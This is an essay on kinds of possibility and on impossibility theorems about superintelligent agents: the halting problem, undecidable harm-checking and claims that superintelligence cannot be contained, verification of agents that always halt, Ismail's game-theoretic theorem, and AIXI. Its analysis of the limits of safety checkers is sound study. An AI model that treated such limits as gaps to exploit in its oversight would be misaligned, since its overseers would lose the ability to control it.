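# Logical, nomological and technological possibility in claims about superintelligent agents

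## Kinds of possibility and what can rule each one out

The claim "a superintelligent agent is possible" has at least three meanings. A superintelligent agent is a system that pursues goals and far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The claim may mean only that this description contains no contradiction (logical possibility). A physicist is more likely to mean that the laws of nature allow such a system (nomological possibility, which most people outside philosophy call physical possibility). An investor or government minister usually wants to know whether some laboratory could build one with the equipment and knowledge it has (technological possibility).

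The sentence "superintelligence is possible" can be true on one reading and false on another. One person may call superintelligence impossible because she thinks nobody in 2026 knows how to build it, even though she finds the idea coherent and consistent with the laws of physics. Another may call it possible because no law of nature forbids it. These claims don't conflict, because the first is about technological possibility and the second is about nomological possibility.

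The word "cannot" is just as loose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012), an entry by the philosopher Boris Kment, opens with ten claims about what cannot be so, which hold for different reasons. Nothing can travel faster than light, because a law of nature forbids it. Nobody can get from London to New York in less than an hour, because no one has built planes that fast. You cannot castle in chess while your king is in check, because it is against the rules, and Fred cannot be the killer, because the evidence clears him. The claims about light and planes both concern speed, but the limits are very different. Light would cover the distance from London to New York in about a fiftieth of a second, so the law of nature allows far faster trips than any plane has made.

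### Logic, law and means

A description fails as a matter of logic when a contradiction follows from it. Sometimes the contradiction lies in plain view, as in "a married bachelor". More often it takes work to find. "The largest prime number" reads like the description of something, and Euclid showed that nothing fits it. Multiply together all the primes up to the supposed largest and add one. The result leaves a remainder of one on division by any of those primes, so it must have a prime factor larger than the supposed largest. Mathematical impossibility of this sort is a failure of logical possibility, since the contradiction follows from definitions and axioms alone. (Philosophers sometimes keep mathematical and logical necessity apart. For someone who wants to build a machine the difference is idle.)

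Passing this test is no great achievement. A teapot that overtakes a beam of light passes it.

*Technology and Epistemic Possibility* (2013), by the philosopher Isaac Record, defines the two narrower grades. A state of affairs is physically possible if the laws of nature do not rule it out. Record means the actual laws, not the account of them in current textbooks, so physical possibility does not vary with the date or with who is asking. His example is nuclear fusion. Fusion experiments have been physically possible for billions of years, as the light of distant stars confirms, but according to Record, scientists could perform them only once they had built the tokamak reactors of the 1950s and 1960s.

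Technological possibility varies with the date and the person. Record defines a course of action as technologically possible for a subject if that subject has access to both the material and the conceptual means to accomplish it. A builder who has no iron, or whose iron is too weak for the span, lacks the material means to build an iron bridge, and the bridge fails. A builder who has the iron but no idea that it could form a truss lacks the conceptual means and never starts. A project that would use up a group's whole budget and take decades is still technologically possible for that group, because difficulty alone does not rule a project out. But the deadline matters, so someone who could learn to dunk a basketball with months of training cannot dunk in this afternoon's game.

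It can be hard to tell which kind of means was missing, even long afterwards. Record discusses a dispute between two historians about the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme of the Second World War. The physicists needed facts about fission, but experiments were too dangerous and expensive, and some of the best mathematicians had failed to solve the equations. The work advanced when they ran the Monte Carlo method, a way of calculating with random numbers, on ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. Peter Galison argues that nothing could have replaced the machine, which would mean that the physicists had lacked hardware. John Agar thinks that older equipment could have done the calculations, in which case they had lacked only an idea. Anyone who says that a laboratory cannot build some AI system should likewise specify whether it lacks chips or ideas, because the two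 are acquired in different ways and at different speeds.

Record treats the conceptual means for an action as available to a subject unless she knows that the action is out of her reach, or her community would expect her to have found that out. He admits that his account therefore counts some actions as technologically possible even though nobody could ever carry them out. He accepts this because he wants the concept for ruling actions out, and a subject really cannot do anything that fails his test. The claim that a laboratory *could* build a superintelligent agent needs a stricter test, under which the makers must actually have the knowledge rather than merely know of no obstacle.

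Philosophers recognise one more kind, metaphysical possibility, which falls between logical and nomological possibility. Gold must have atomic number 79, since a metal with any other atomic number, however similar, would not be gold. Scientists had to learn this by experiment, because reasoning about the word could not have revealed it. So gold with atomic number 78 is impossible, although its description contains no contradiction. Metaphysical possibility matters little to the argument over superintelligence, because people define a superintelligent agent by what it can do, not by an inner nature like gold's. A critic may insist that a machine with all the right abilities would still lack true intelligence, but its abilities and their effects on everyone else would be the same.

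### How the grades fit together

The three kinds of possibility are nested. Philosophers describe them using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. The logically possible worlds, whose descriptions contain no contradiction, form the largest set. The nomologically possible worlds are the subset that obey the actual laws of nature. Technological possibility is narrower still and covers only the outcomes that a particular group of people could bring about from their present situation.

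If a description contains a contradiction, the laws of nature cannot allow anything that fits it, and nobody can build such a thing on any budget. Once somebody has built a thing, we know that it is both nomologically and logically possible. Natural examples also show what the laws of nature allow, so the human brain shows that they allow human-level intelligence.

Many bad arguments about AI infer that something is nomologically impossible because nobody can do it yet, or that it is nomologically or technologically possible because the idea is coherent. In 1900 no laboratory could perform a fusion experiment, but the laws of physics allowed fusion, and the sun was already fusing hydrogen. Similarly, a consistent story about a machine that outthinks humanity removes one possible objection, but it isn't evidence that the laws of nature allow such a machine, still less that a company can build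 one by 2030. The physicist David Deutsch holds that people can achieve anything those laws allow, given the right knowledge. Even if he is right, a particular company may not have that knowledge by a particular date.

Both rules also need the description to stay the same throughout, and a lot of errors come from changing it partway. A proof that no machine can do some task perfectly implies that nobody can build a machine that does it perfectly, but not that nobody can build one that does it well, because "does it well" describes a different machine.

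### Proofs, laws and failures

People give different grounds for calling something impossible depending on the kind of possibility they mean. To show that something is logically impossible, they use a reductio proof, which assumes that the thing exists and derives a contradiction. Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime is an example. Such a proof would hold even if the laws of nature were different, and no agent, however intelligent, could ever make what it rules out. But it applies only to the exact description it assumes. Euclid's proof still allows for a largest known prime, and computer searches have pushed that record past forty million digits.

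A no-go law is a law of physics, or a theorem drawn from one, that forbids a class of processes under stated conditions. It applies only under those conditions. Record borrows an example from George Seddon: an iron bar cannot float on water. Seddon specified a bar because a needle can rest on the surface tension, and the liner *Queen Mary* floated. Shipbuilders make metal float without breaking the law that sinks the bar, by shaping the metal so that it pushes aside more water. People also know the laws of nature only through their theories, so a ban derived from a theory is only as secure as that theory, a reservation that does not arise for Euclid. The speed-of-light limit is very secure.

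An engineering failure is an unsuccessful attempt to build something or to make it do a task. Its great advantage over a proof is that it concerns a real system, so nobody has to ask whether the assumptions fit the machine. But it shows only that those makers did not succeed with those methods at that time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry contrasts laws of nature with a sentence such as "No emerald has ever decorated a royal crown". That may be true, but it would have been false if a few rulers had had different tastes, whereas no change in taste would have let a body travel faster than light. "No machine has ever done this" appears to be the same kind of sentence as the one about emeralds. It may be true because of some deep obstacle, or because nobody had enough memory or nobody had tried the obvious method. A long run of failures by well-equipped people is stronger evidence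 than a single failure, though it is still mainly evidence against the approaches they tried.

Arguments that hold for all time tend to apply only to a narrowly defined kind of system, while evidence about real systems tends to become outdated. Showing that nobody will ever build a superintelligent agent of any design requires a proof or a law of nature whose assumptions hold for every such agent. The weak point in such an argument is probably that some designs don't satisfy those assumptions.

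### Possible for all anyone knows

A fourth kind of possibility, epistemic possibility, does not nest with the other three. Record starts from the usual definition in philosophy, which is that a claim is epistemically possible for a person if she does not know it to be false. If she has lost her keys and has not looked on the table, then for her they may be on the table. This depends only on what she knows, so it holds even if the keys are somewhere else.

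The definition needs some care because a person who has never considered whether 4 + 3 = 9 does not, on some views, know that it is false, yet it would be odd to say that for her it may be true. Philosophers have therefore added conditions about what she could find out. Ian Hacking imagined the mate of a salvage ship who misreads an old log and says that the wreck may be in the bay where they are. The log shows that the ship went down at least thirty miles further south. Hacking concludes that the mate has said something false, since a practicable check would have excluded the bay. On such a view, we learn little when someone who has not looked into a question says "it may be possible, for all I know."

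In mathematics, what counts as epistemically possible depends heavily on how much checking is demanded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defines epistemic necessity by what a person's evidence could establish together with ideal reasoning, without cognitive limits. By that standard, no refutable mathematical claim is ever epistemically possible, even before anyone has refuted it, because an ideal reasoner could refute it. Hacking's standard, which demands only practicable checking, fits people better. When Record wrote, nobody had proved or disproved Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Both answers were epistemically possible for every mathematician alive, although one of them was necessarily false.

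Matrix multiplication illustrates the difference. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying two matrices is among the most common operations in computing. To get one entry of the product, one multiplies a row of the first matrix by a column of the second, number by number, and adds the results. For two n-by-n matrices, this takes about n³ multiplications. According to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), people thought for centuries that no method could be faster. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that two-by-two matrices require eight multiplications, but failed and eventually discovered that seven are enough.

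Strassen's method saves one multiplication on two-by-two matrices, and the saving compounds on larger ones. A large matrix can be divided into four blocks, which are treated as the entries of a two-by-two matrix. The method then needs seven products of blocks instead of eight, and each of those products can be computed the same way. Every doubling of n therefore multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the total grows as n to the power log₂ 7, about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest such power that any method can reach, up to arbitrarily small margins. It cannot be below 2, because any method has to produce all n² entries of the answer.

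Many researchers expected ω to be exactly 2. Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine, "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful", and added that it is hard to tell scientific thinking from wishful thinking here. Strassen did not believe it was 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues over the decades who were extremely confident that it was. He was sceptical each time because he saw no strong argument for 2, though he had none for a higher value either.

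The evidence was thin on both sides. The best methods had lowered the upper bound on the exponent to about 2.371, where it hardly moved; one advance in 2020 reduced it by roughly one hundred-thousandth. For the lower bound, mathematicians had shown only that the number of operations must exceed n² by a constant factor such as 2.5, which has no effect on the exponent. In early October 2026, OpenAI used AI to bring the upper bound down to 9/4, or 2.25, and on 24 November it released a proof that no method can do better. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) sketches the argument, which is a proof by contradiction. Suppose some algorithm beats 9/4 by a fixed margin. One could then use it repeatedly to shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. But a separate theorem sets a minimum size for such networks,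 and enough rounds of shrinking would go below it, so no such algorithm exists. The exponent is proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and an independent rebuild of that proof passed two separate checking programs, according to *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026).

Until November 2026, a matrix multiplication method with exponent 2 was possible for all anyone knew, but it was never mathematically possible. The proof changed only what people knew, and the experts' earlier confidence had reflected their own state of knowledge.

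The history of the bound also shows that a lack of progress can look like a limit on what is possible. For decades nobody got far below 2.37, and by 2021 Umans thought that the prevailing family of methods was unlikely to reach 2. The obstacle lay in those methods, and a different approach got past it. After the October result, Maier reports, Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam showed that 9/4 was the best bound the new kind of argument could yield. Some other method might still have done better, as had just happened at 2.37. The November theorem ruled out any further improvement because it covers every algorithm of the relevant type.

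A method for multiplying matrices can have an excellent exponent and still be useless at any size a computer could store, because the exponent only describes how the work grows as matrices become arbitrarily large. In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, the computer scientist Rafael Pass (2026) gives an explicit algorithm whose exponent can be brought as close to 9/4 as one likes. He calls it "galactic" because the constant factors that the exponent ignores are enormous. Engineers therefore have the algorithm but cannot use it to speed up any real calculation.

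OpenAI's paper, though not the Lean proof, also gives a lower bound for each matrix size: at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, that is about 3 million. The textbook method takes about 1.07 billion multiplications, and Strassen's, run all the way down to single numbers, takes about 282 million. The theorem does not rule out methods that need between 3 million and 282 million. It also does not apply to matrices full of zeros, where most of the work can be skipped, to approximate answers, or to the time a faster chip saves on each multiplication. A superintelligent agent might make progress on all of these, but it would not find a general method with an exponent of 2.2.

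## Proofs by contradiction: detecting all harm and never being outplayed

Two arguments about advanced AI are proofs by contradiction, like Euclid's. One assumes there is a program that can tell, for any program, whether running it would harm people. The other assumes there is an agent that no human outperforms in any game.

### The halting problem

Some programs stop, such as one that prints the numbers from 1 to 100, and others run for ever, such as one that jumps back to its first line whenever it reaches its last. For many programs, it is harder to tell whether they stop. For example, a program could test Goldbach's conjecture on one even number after another and stop at the first exception. Knowing whether this program stops would settle the conjecture.

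The halting problem asks for a general method: a program that takes any program P and any input x and, after a finite time, correctly outputs whether P stops on x. No such program exists. Suppose that one did, and call it Halts. A programmer could then use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program P as its input and works as follows:

1. Run Halts to find out whether P stops when its input is its own text.
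2. If the output is "stops", loop for ever.
3. If the output is "runs for ever", stop.

We now run Contrary on its own text. If Halts outputs that Contrary stops on this input, Contrary loops forever. If Halts outputs that Contrary runs forever, Contrary stops. Halts is wrong in both cases, and since the argument assumes nothing about how Halts works, the same argument rules out every candidate.

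Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because it can be drawn as a table. Each row is a program, each column is one of the same programs used as an input, in the same order, and each cell records whether the row's program stops on the column's input. Contrary does the opposite of what the diagonal cells record, so it differs from the first program on the first input, from the second on the second, and so on. It therefore cannot be in the table, which was supposed to list every program.

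The theorem is usually attributed to Alan Turing. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) collects and questions many of these attributions. Turing's 1936 paper dealt with machines that print digits forever, and later authors restated the result in terms of whether a machine stops. Turing's paper also introduced the Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite list of instructions and an unlimited tape for memory.

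The proof strictly covers only Turing machines, so whether it also covers every superintelligent agent depends on physics. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that under current physical theories, no physical system can compute anything a Turing machine cannot. Quantum computers solve some problems faster, but an ordinary computer can still simulate them, though slowly. If Fox is right, no agent will ever solve the halting problem, however intelligent.

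### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this result to harm in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), whose 2021 journal version drew wide press attention. They model a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives a description D of the state of the world and acts on its output. They then ask whether another program, Harm, could correctly determine, for every R and D, whether running R on D would harm humans. To give Harm the best chance, they assume that a precise definition of harm already exists.

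For any program T and input I, we can write a program HaltHarm that first runs T on I and, if T halts, runs a routine that certainly harms someone. Running T harms nobody, because T only computes and has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm if and only if T halts on I, so running Harm on HaltHarm would determine whether T halts on I. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Therefore Harm cannot exist.

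This construction does not require intelligence. T may be ten lines long, and the argument applies equally to text editors. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, generalises the argument. If some programs have a given property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no program can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. Computer scientists call such questions undecidable.

Every candidate for Harm therefore gives a wrong answer, or no answer, about at least one program. This does not imply that there is a program about which every checker fails. A single program with a single input either does harm or doesn't, so a checker that always outputs "harmful" or one that always outputs "harmless" is right about it, even if we don't know which. Undecidability is a property of the whole infinite collection of programs, not of any one program in it.

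Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers as an example, but later work on them weakens the pessimistic reading. A busy beaver is the Turing machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among machines with a given number of internal states. No program can identify busy beavers in general. In 2016 the record for five states belonged to a machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, and there were about 40 other five-state machines that people believed ran for ever but could not prove did. In 2024 the volunteers of the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of these cases in a computer-checked proof, which confirmed the record. The general problem is still undecidable, but they solved the five-state case by finding arguments that fitted those particular machines.

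To extend the result from all programs to one superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that the machine's program can simulate any Turing machine and that its language includes an operation that harms humans. A machine that carried out whatever instructions it received would inherit the problem, since its input could be HaltHarm. But a machine that can simulate any program need not act on what it simulates. It could run T on request, report the result and never go on to the harmful routine. Whether its computations lead to harmful actions depends on its design, and the theorem does not settle that.

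Accounts of the result differ on this point. Despite its title, the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* correctly explains that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would do harm. IMDEA Networks, in *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the team had shown control of a superintelligent AI to be impossible. Broader readings still appear. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, infer from undecidability that perfect alignment, meaning an AI that always acts in accordance with human values, is mathematically unattainable. Undecidability alone does not support that inference, because being unable to sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones does not prevent someone from writing a safe one. *Response to 'Superintelligence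 cannot be contained'* (2021), published by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk within weeks of the journal version, makes the related point that the argument leaves room for practical work on the safety of future systems.

Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude from Rice's theorem that people may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived, because no program can decide whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox objects that the theorem covers only what a program outputs, whereas intelligence surely depends on speed as well. Few people would call a chatbot intelligent if it took a year to produce each brilliant answer. If speed is part of the definition, Rice's theorem does not apply directly, but the question remains open, since Fox also shows that some properties outside the theorem's scope are undecidable. Fox concedes that detecting harm is undecidable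 as Alfonseca and colleagues define the problem, so the dispute there is over the definition.

### Programs that people can check

Harm was required to give a correct answer for every program. The contradiction disappears if it doesn't always have to answer. A checker could output "safe" when it finds a proof that a program is harmless, and "don't know" otherwise. It would never pass a harmful program, but it would reject some harmless ones, including HaltHarm when T runs for ever and the checker cannot prove that it does. Software engineers already use such one-sided tools.

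Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works for restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling. They doubt that it could help with superintelligence, because a superintelligent machine would use a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation) and take the state of the world as its input. The point about language is weak, because the makers of a program don't have to verify everything that its language can express. C is Turing-complete, and in 2009 researchers in Australia proved that the seL4 operating-system kernel, written in C, meets its specification. The point about the world is stronger, because a proof of harmlessness needs an exact statement of what counts as harm and a model of what the machine's outputs will cause, and nobody has either. But the halting problem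 is not the reason people lack this knowledge.

Limits on time and memory change the mathematics more directly. A computer with k bits of memory can be in at most 2^k states. If a program with a fixed input has not stopped after 2^k steps, the computer has been in some state twice. Each state fixes the next, so the computer will repeat the same cycle forever. Running the program for 2^k steps therefore shows whether it stops. The diagonal argument does not rule out a checker for k-bit computers, because the checker needs more than k bits, and Contrary, which contains the checker, is too big to be one of the programs it tests.

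Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, build a positive proposal on this, first put forward in their *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). They would start from components that provably behave well and combine them only by operations that provably preserve good behaviour. This would give an unlimited supply of systems that need no testing afterwards. They also want every system to reach a final state after a bounded number of steps. An ordinary neural network already does this, since it performs a fixed number of operations such as addition and multiplication and then delivers its output. If its input is L bits long, one can in principle run it on all 2^L inputs and have a "judge" program rate each output.

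Trying every possible input would work only in principle. An input of 300 bits, fewer than forty characters of ordinary text, has about 10^90 possible values, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore call the problem decidable but intractable, meaning that a method exists but needs more resources than anyone could have. They suggest methods that need less computation because they exploit the structure of the network, or a filter that replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless one, but both still require somebody to write the judge.

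Loops bring back the original difficulty. A language model produces text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, which may never come, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of steps. But an agent program that calls the model repeatedly may still run for ever, even though each call finishes. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state, which works. They also propose a penalty that grows with running time until it outweighs any possible reward, and they treat this as a guarantee too, which seems wrong. A penalty gives the agent a reason to stop, but it guarantees stopping only if the agent maximises the intended score, which is part of what they set out to verify. They do acknowledge the main limit of the approach, which is that a system that always halts can still be misaligned, and halting only makes it decidable whether it is.

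Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replied in June with *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, which accepts that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe. It denies that this helps with a system that rewrites itself, because the guarantee would have to cover every finite configuration the system might turn into. The argument uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. For any Turing machine, one can write a logical sentence that is true of a finite structure only if the structure records a run of the machine from start to stop. Such a structure exists exactly when the machine stops. A program that could tell, for any sentence, whether it holds in all finite structures would therefore solve the halting problem.

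The theorem is correct, and it shows that finiteness alone does not make universal guarantees computable. It is less of an obstacle for a maker who checks one change at a time. By Gumbau Mezquita's own account, each particular configuration is decidable, so a maker could demand a proof for the next version before installing it and refuse any version that lacks one. This would rule out some safe improvements because they lack a proof. The remaining problem is the amount of computation required. Gumbau Mezquita compares the task to chess, where a perfect move always exists but nobody can search all of the roughly 10^44 positions to find it.

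### An agent that no human outplays

Contrary wins by reading a prediction about itself and doing the opposite. In *Political economy of superhuman AI*, the game theorist Ismail (2022) gives a human a similar advantage over a machine. His theorem concerns two-player games in which the players take turns, see every move and finish after a finite number of moves. Because some games favour whoever starts, each player goes first equally often. One player outperforms the other if that player's expected payoff is strictly higher no matter how many times they repeat the contest.

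An AI counts as superhuman, on Ismail's definition, if it outperforms a representative human in at least one game, if the human outperforms it in none, and if experts would not judge its strategy below the human average in any game. He proves that no such AI exists under three assumptions:

- *Freedom of the Mind*: nobody else has access to the human's brain, so the AI cannot copy it digitally and predict the human's choices.
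- *Access*: the human may read and copy the AI's source code, and so knows its strategy throughout the game.
- *Rationality*: the human chooses whatever strategy earns the most against the AI's.

The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players share a pot that grows until one of them stops the game. In a ten-turn version with payoffs that fit the bounds in Ismail's proof, the player to move on each turn either stops or passes. Whoever stops on turn n gets n + 1 points and the other gets n − 1. If nobody stops, the player who moved first gets 12 and the other gets 10.

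We can work out the best play by reasoning backwards from the end. On turn 10 stopping earns 11 and passing earns 10, so a player who wants the most points stops. The opponent foresees this on turn 9, where stopping earns 10 and passing will earn only 9, and so stops then. The same reasoning applies on every earlier turn. If both players always respond in the best way to each other, the game ends on turn 1 with scores of 2 and 0. In experiments with long centipede games of this kind, people overwhelmingly pass at the first opportunity, and both players do much better.

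From here the contradiction takes four steps.

1. Suppose that the AI moves first and stops at once with a probability above 0.75. Even with the best luck it then averages less than 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 12 = 4.5 points. Experts would call that below average, so a superhuman AI must pass on the first turn at least a quarter of the time.
2. By Access, the human knows the AI's strategy. By Rationality, the human plays the best response to it. If the AI plans to stop on turn 8, for instance, the human stops on turn 7 and wins by 8 to 6.
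3. By Freedom of the Mind, the AI cannot predict this and adjust. If each were responding in the best way to the other, the game would end on turn 1, which step 1 excludes.
4. The human therefore earns more than the AI over both seats, and so outperforms it. A superhuman AI is one that no human outperforms, so there is no such AI.

Step 4 has a gap, because Ismail lets the AI randomise and the human aims to score as many points as possible, not to outscore the AI. Suppose that in the ten-turn version the AI passes on its first two turns and then stops with probability 0.6 on each later turn. The human can read that probability in the code but cannot foresee the draws. The human's best response is to keep passing, stopping only at turn 10 if that turn is the human's. The human then averages about 6.3 points to the AI's 8.1 when moving first, and 5.3 to the AI's 7.1 when moving second. All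 three assumptions hold and the AI plays well by human standards, yet the human still scores less than the AI. With these payoffs, the proof therefore needs a further assumption, either that the AI does not randomise or that the human can foresee its draws.

Even with the gap repaired, a defender of superintelligence can reject any of the theorem's three assumptions. Access is the easiest to reject. Companies can keep their code private, and a person who had the billions of numbers inside a large neural network could not read a strategy off them. Rationality requires a human who can compute the best reply in every game, including chess. Freedom of the Mind rules out prediction altogether, although people predict one another tolerably well without copying brains. Ismail himself says that if any one of the three fails, a superhuman AI may exist. He presents the theorem as a reason to regulate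 the digital copying of brains and make AI research widely accessible, not as a forecast that superhuman AI will never come.

The definition is even easier to give up. People can fear a superintelligent agent without assuming that it is unbeatable in every game against an opponent who has read its plans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to start the modern debate, described an intellect better than the best human brains in "practically every field", and such an intellect could still lose a few centipede games. Similarly, a chess engine might well lose to an opponent who always knew its next move in advance, but it would still beat every human who played without that help.

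*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys dozens of such theorems and sorts them by mechanism. The deduction category covers results in which self-reference or an infinite domain makes certainty impossible, including the halting problem, Rice's theorem and the result of Alfonseca and colleagues. The other categories are induction (finite experience fits too many theories), indistinguishability (different systems produce the same data), trade-offs between incompatible goals, and intractability, which comes up again below in an argument about learning from human data. This version of the survey predates Ismail's theorem, but his proof belongs with the earlier work it lists under deduction on self-referential beliefs between players of a game. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that deductive results rule out 100 per cent guarantees, which is a fair description of what the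 harm theorem shows. They also warn that some of the theorems are too specific or rest on hidden assumptions, and they note a doubt about the definition of "superhuman" in an older result on the unpredictability of superhuman AI.

### Whether superhuman intelligence is well defined

Some critics argue that if "general intelligence" or "superhuman" has no definite meaning, there is no description to test for contradictions, and a claim that such a machine is possible is neither true nor false.

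Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes this argument formally about artificial general intelligence (AGI), starting with three popular definitions. "Human-level intelligence" lacks a standard of comparison, because people differ and nobody has fixed the tasks or the resources. "Able to solve any problem" is impossible if the problems include the halting problem, and if they don't, its meaning depends entirely on which problems are chosen. "Able to learn anything" runs into the no-free-lunch theorems, according to which all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible pattern in the data.

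Majumdar then defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution that fixes how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources. The central theorem is that the same agent can count as AGI under one distribution and fail under another. The proof uses an agent that does well on one task and badly on another, which passes if the distribution gives all the weight to the first task and fails if it gives all the weight to the second. Majumdar concludes that claims about AGI that leave the distribution unspecified are "not false but undefined".

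That proof shows why a claim about AGI should come with a list of tasks, but it is a much weaker argument that no absolute claim makes sense. The same proof would show that "good athlete" is undefined, since some people run well and swim badly. If one agent outscores another on every task, it has the higher average under every distribution, so we can say which is better without knowing the distribution. Majumdar also proves that, for a finite list of tasks, an agent's lowest average over all distributions equals its score on its worst task. Majumdar reads this as ruling out any standard that ignores the distribution, but an agent that is good enough at its worst task meets the standard under every distribution. Defining a superintelligent agent as one that far exceeds the best humans at *nearly* all cognitive work does leave some dependence on the distribution, because a perverse one could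 put all its weight on the exceptions.

Nine years earlier, on 1 April 2017, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) had parodied this type of objection in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which offers seven proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human. The argument from definition is that "human-level largeness" could refer to height, weight, volume or even "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". Any machine will exceed humans on some of these infinitely many measures and fall short on others, so talk of supersized machines is "not even wrong". Other sections parody other objections to machine intelligence, arguing that humans already have universal largeness because they can stand on chairs or on each other's shoulders, and that a human and a machine together will always be larger than the machine alone. The last proof moves from quantum mechanics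 through Gödel's incompleteness theorem, skips the technical details and concludes that machines cannot be large.

The parody works because everybody knows that cranes are larger than people, even without having settled on a measure of size. An argument that would also rule out cranes must contain a mistake, and the argument from definition wrongly assumes that a vague comparison has no clear cases. The parody concedes in a footnote that lamp posts are already taller than people, just as chess programs are already better than people at chess, but says that the predictions concern a more general largeness. Cranes are larger in that sense too, because they are taller, heavier and more voluminous than people.

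The analogy could fail there. Measures of size tend to rise together for simple physical reasons. A solid object that doubles in every dimension, for example, becomes eight times as heavy. Nothing so simple ties one mental ability to another. A pocket calculator beats every human at long division but can do only arithmetic, and machines might remain far better than people at some kinds of work and worse at others. "Superintelligent" would then have few or no clear cases, and Majumdar's demand for a list of tasks would be hard to refuse. Cranes also exist, whereas the parody includes no example of a machine that outthinks people in every domain.

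## Consistent designs that no computer could run: AIXI and the complete lookup table

Nobody has built a machine that outthinks people in every domain, but one can be defined exactly. In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed an agent called AIXI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI is a rule for choosing actions in any world that a computer program could generate. The rule contains no contradiction, but no computer can follow it. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that looks up its side of every conversation in a stored table, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. His description is also consistent, but the table would not fit into the observable universe.

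### How AIXI chooses

AIXI and its environment take turns. On each turn the agent outputs an action, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. It aims for the highest total reward up to some final turn. An agent that knew how its environment worked could simply calculate the best course. AIXI doesn't know, so it considers every program that might be producing its inputs. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the rule in a form that comes to this:

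next action = first action of the plan p that maximises Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q)

The sum runs over every program q that, given the agent's past actions, outputs exactly the observations and rewards the agent received. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight and simple explanations count most. Hutter took this weighting from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. V(p, q) is the total future reward if the agent follows plan p and q is the true environment. A plan specifies an action for every possible series of inputs. After each turn, AIXI drops the programs whose predictions were wrong and repeats the calculation.

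For a small example, suppose the agent has two buttons. It has pressed left, right and left, and received 1, 0 and 1 points. Really there would be infinitely many programs that fit this record, but suppose there are three:

- *A*, 10 bits long: left pays 1 and right pays 0.
- *B*, 12 bits long: odd turns pay 1 and even turns pay 0, whichever button the agent presses.
- *C*, 14 bits long: left pays 1, while right pays 0 up to turn 3 and 10 from turn 4 onwards.

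A, B and C have weights in the ratio 16 to 4 to 1. If turn 4 is the last, pressing left earns 1 under A and C and nothing under B, a weighted average of 17/21, or about 0.8. Pressing right earns 10 under C and nothing under A or B, a weighted average of 10/21, or about 0.5. AIXI therefore presses left.

With ten turns left, the best plan is to press right once, keep pressing it if the reward is 10, and otherwise go back to left. This earns 9 under A, 5 under B and 100 under C, a weighted average of about 12.6, compared with about 9.0 for pressing left throughout. AIXI therefore presses right, although it gives C a weight of only 1 in 21. The formula contains no separate instruction to explore, but exploring raises the expected total whenever enough turns remain to use what the agent learns.

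### Why no program computes it

To apply the rule, AIXI has to identify which programs fit the past. Some programs run forever without producing their next output, and identifying those programs in general would require solving the halting problem. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a short proof that no version of AIXI is computable. The proof works much like the program Contrary.

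No program can compute AIXI's choices. Suppose one did. Someone could then write an environment that runs a copy of that program to predict the agent's every move. The environment gives a reward of 0 each turn until the agent first departs from the prediction, and 1 on every turn after that. This environment is itself a program, so AIXI gives it some weight w greater than zero. An AIXI agent placed in it receives no reward while it follows the predictions, and its expected reward from continuing to follow them falls towards zero. Its expected reward from departing never falls below w, because the environment is always consistent with the agent's past observations and rewards. AIXI must therefore depart eventually. But the copy makes exactly the same choices as AIXI, so AIXI cannot depart from its predictions, which contradicts the assumption that a program computes its choices.

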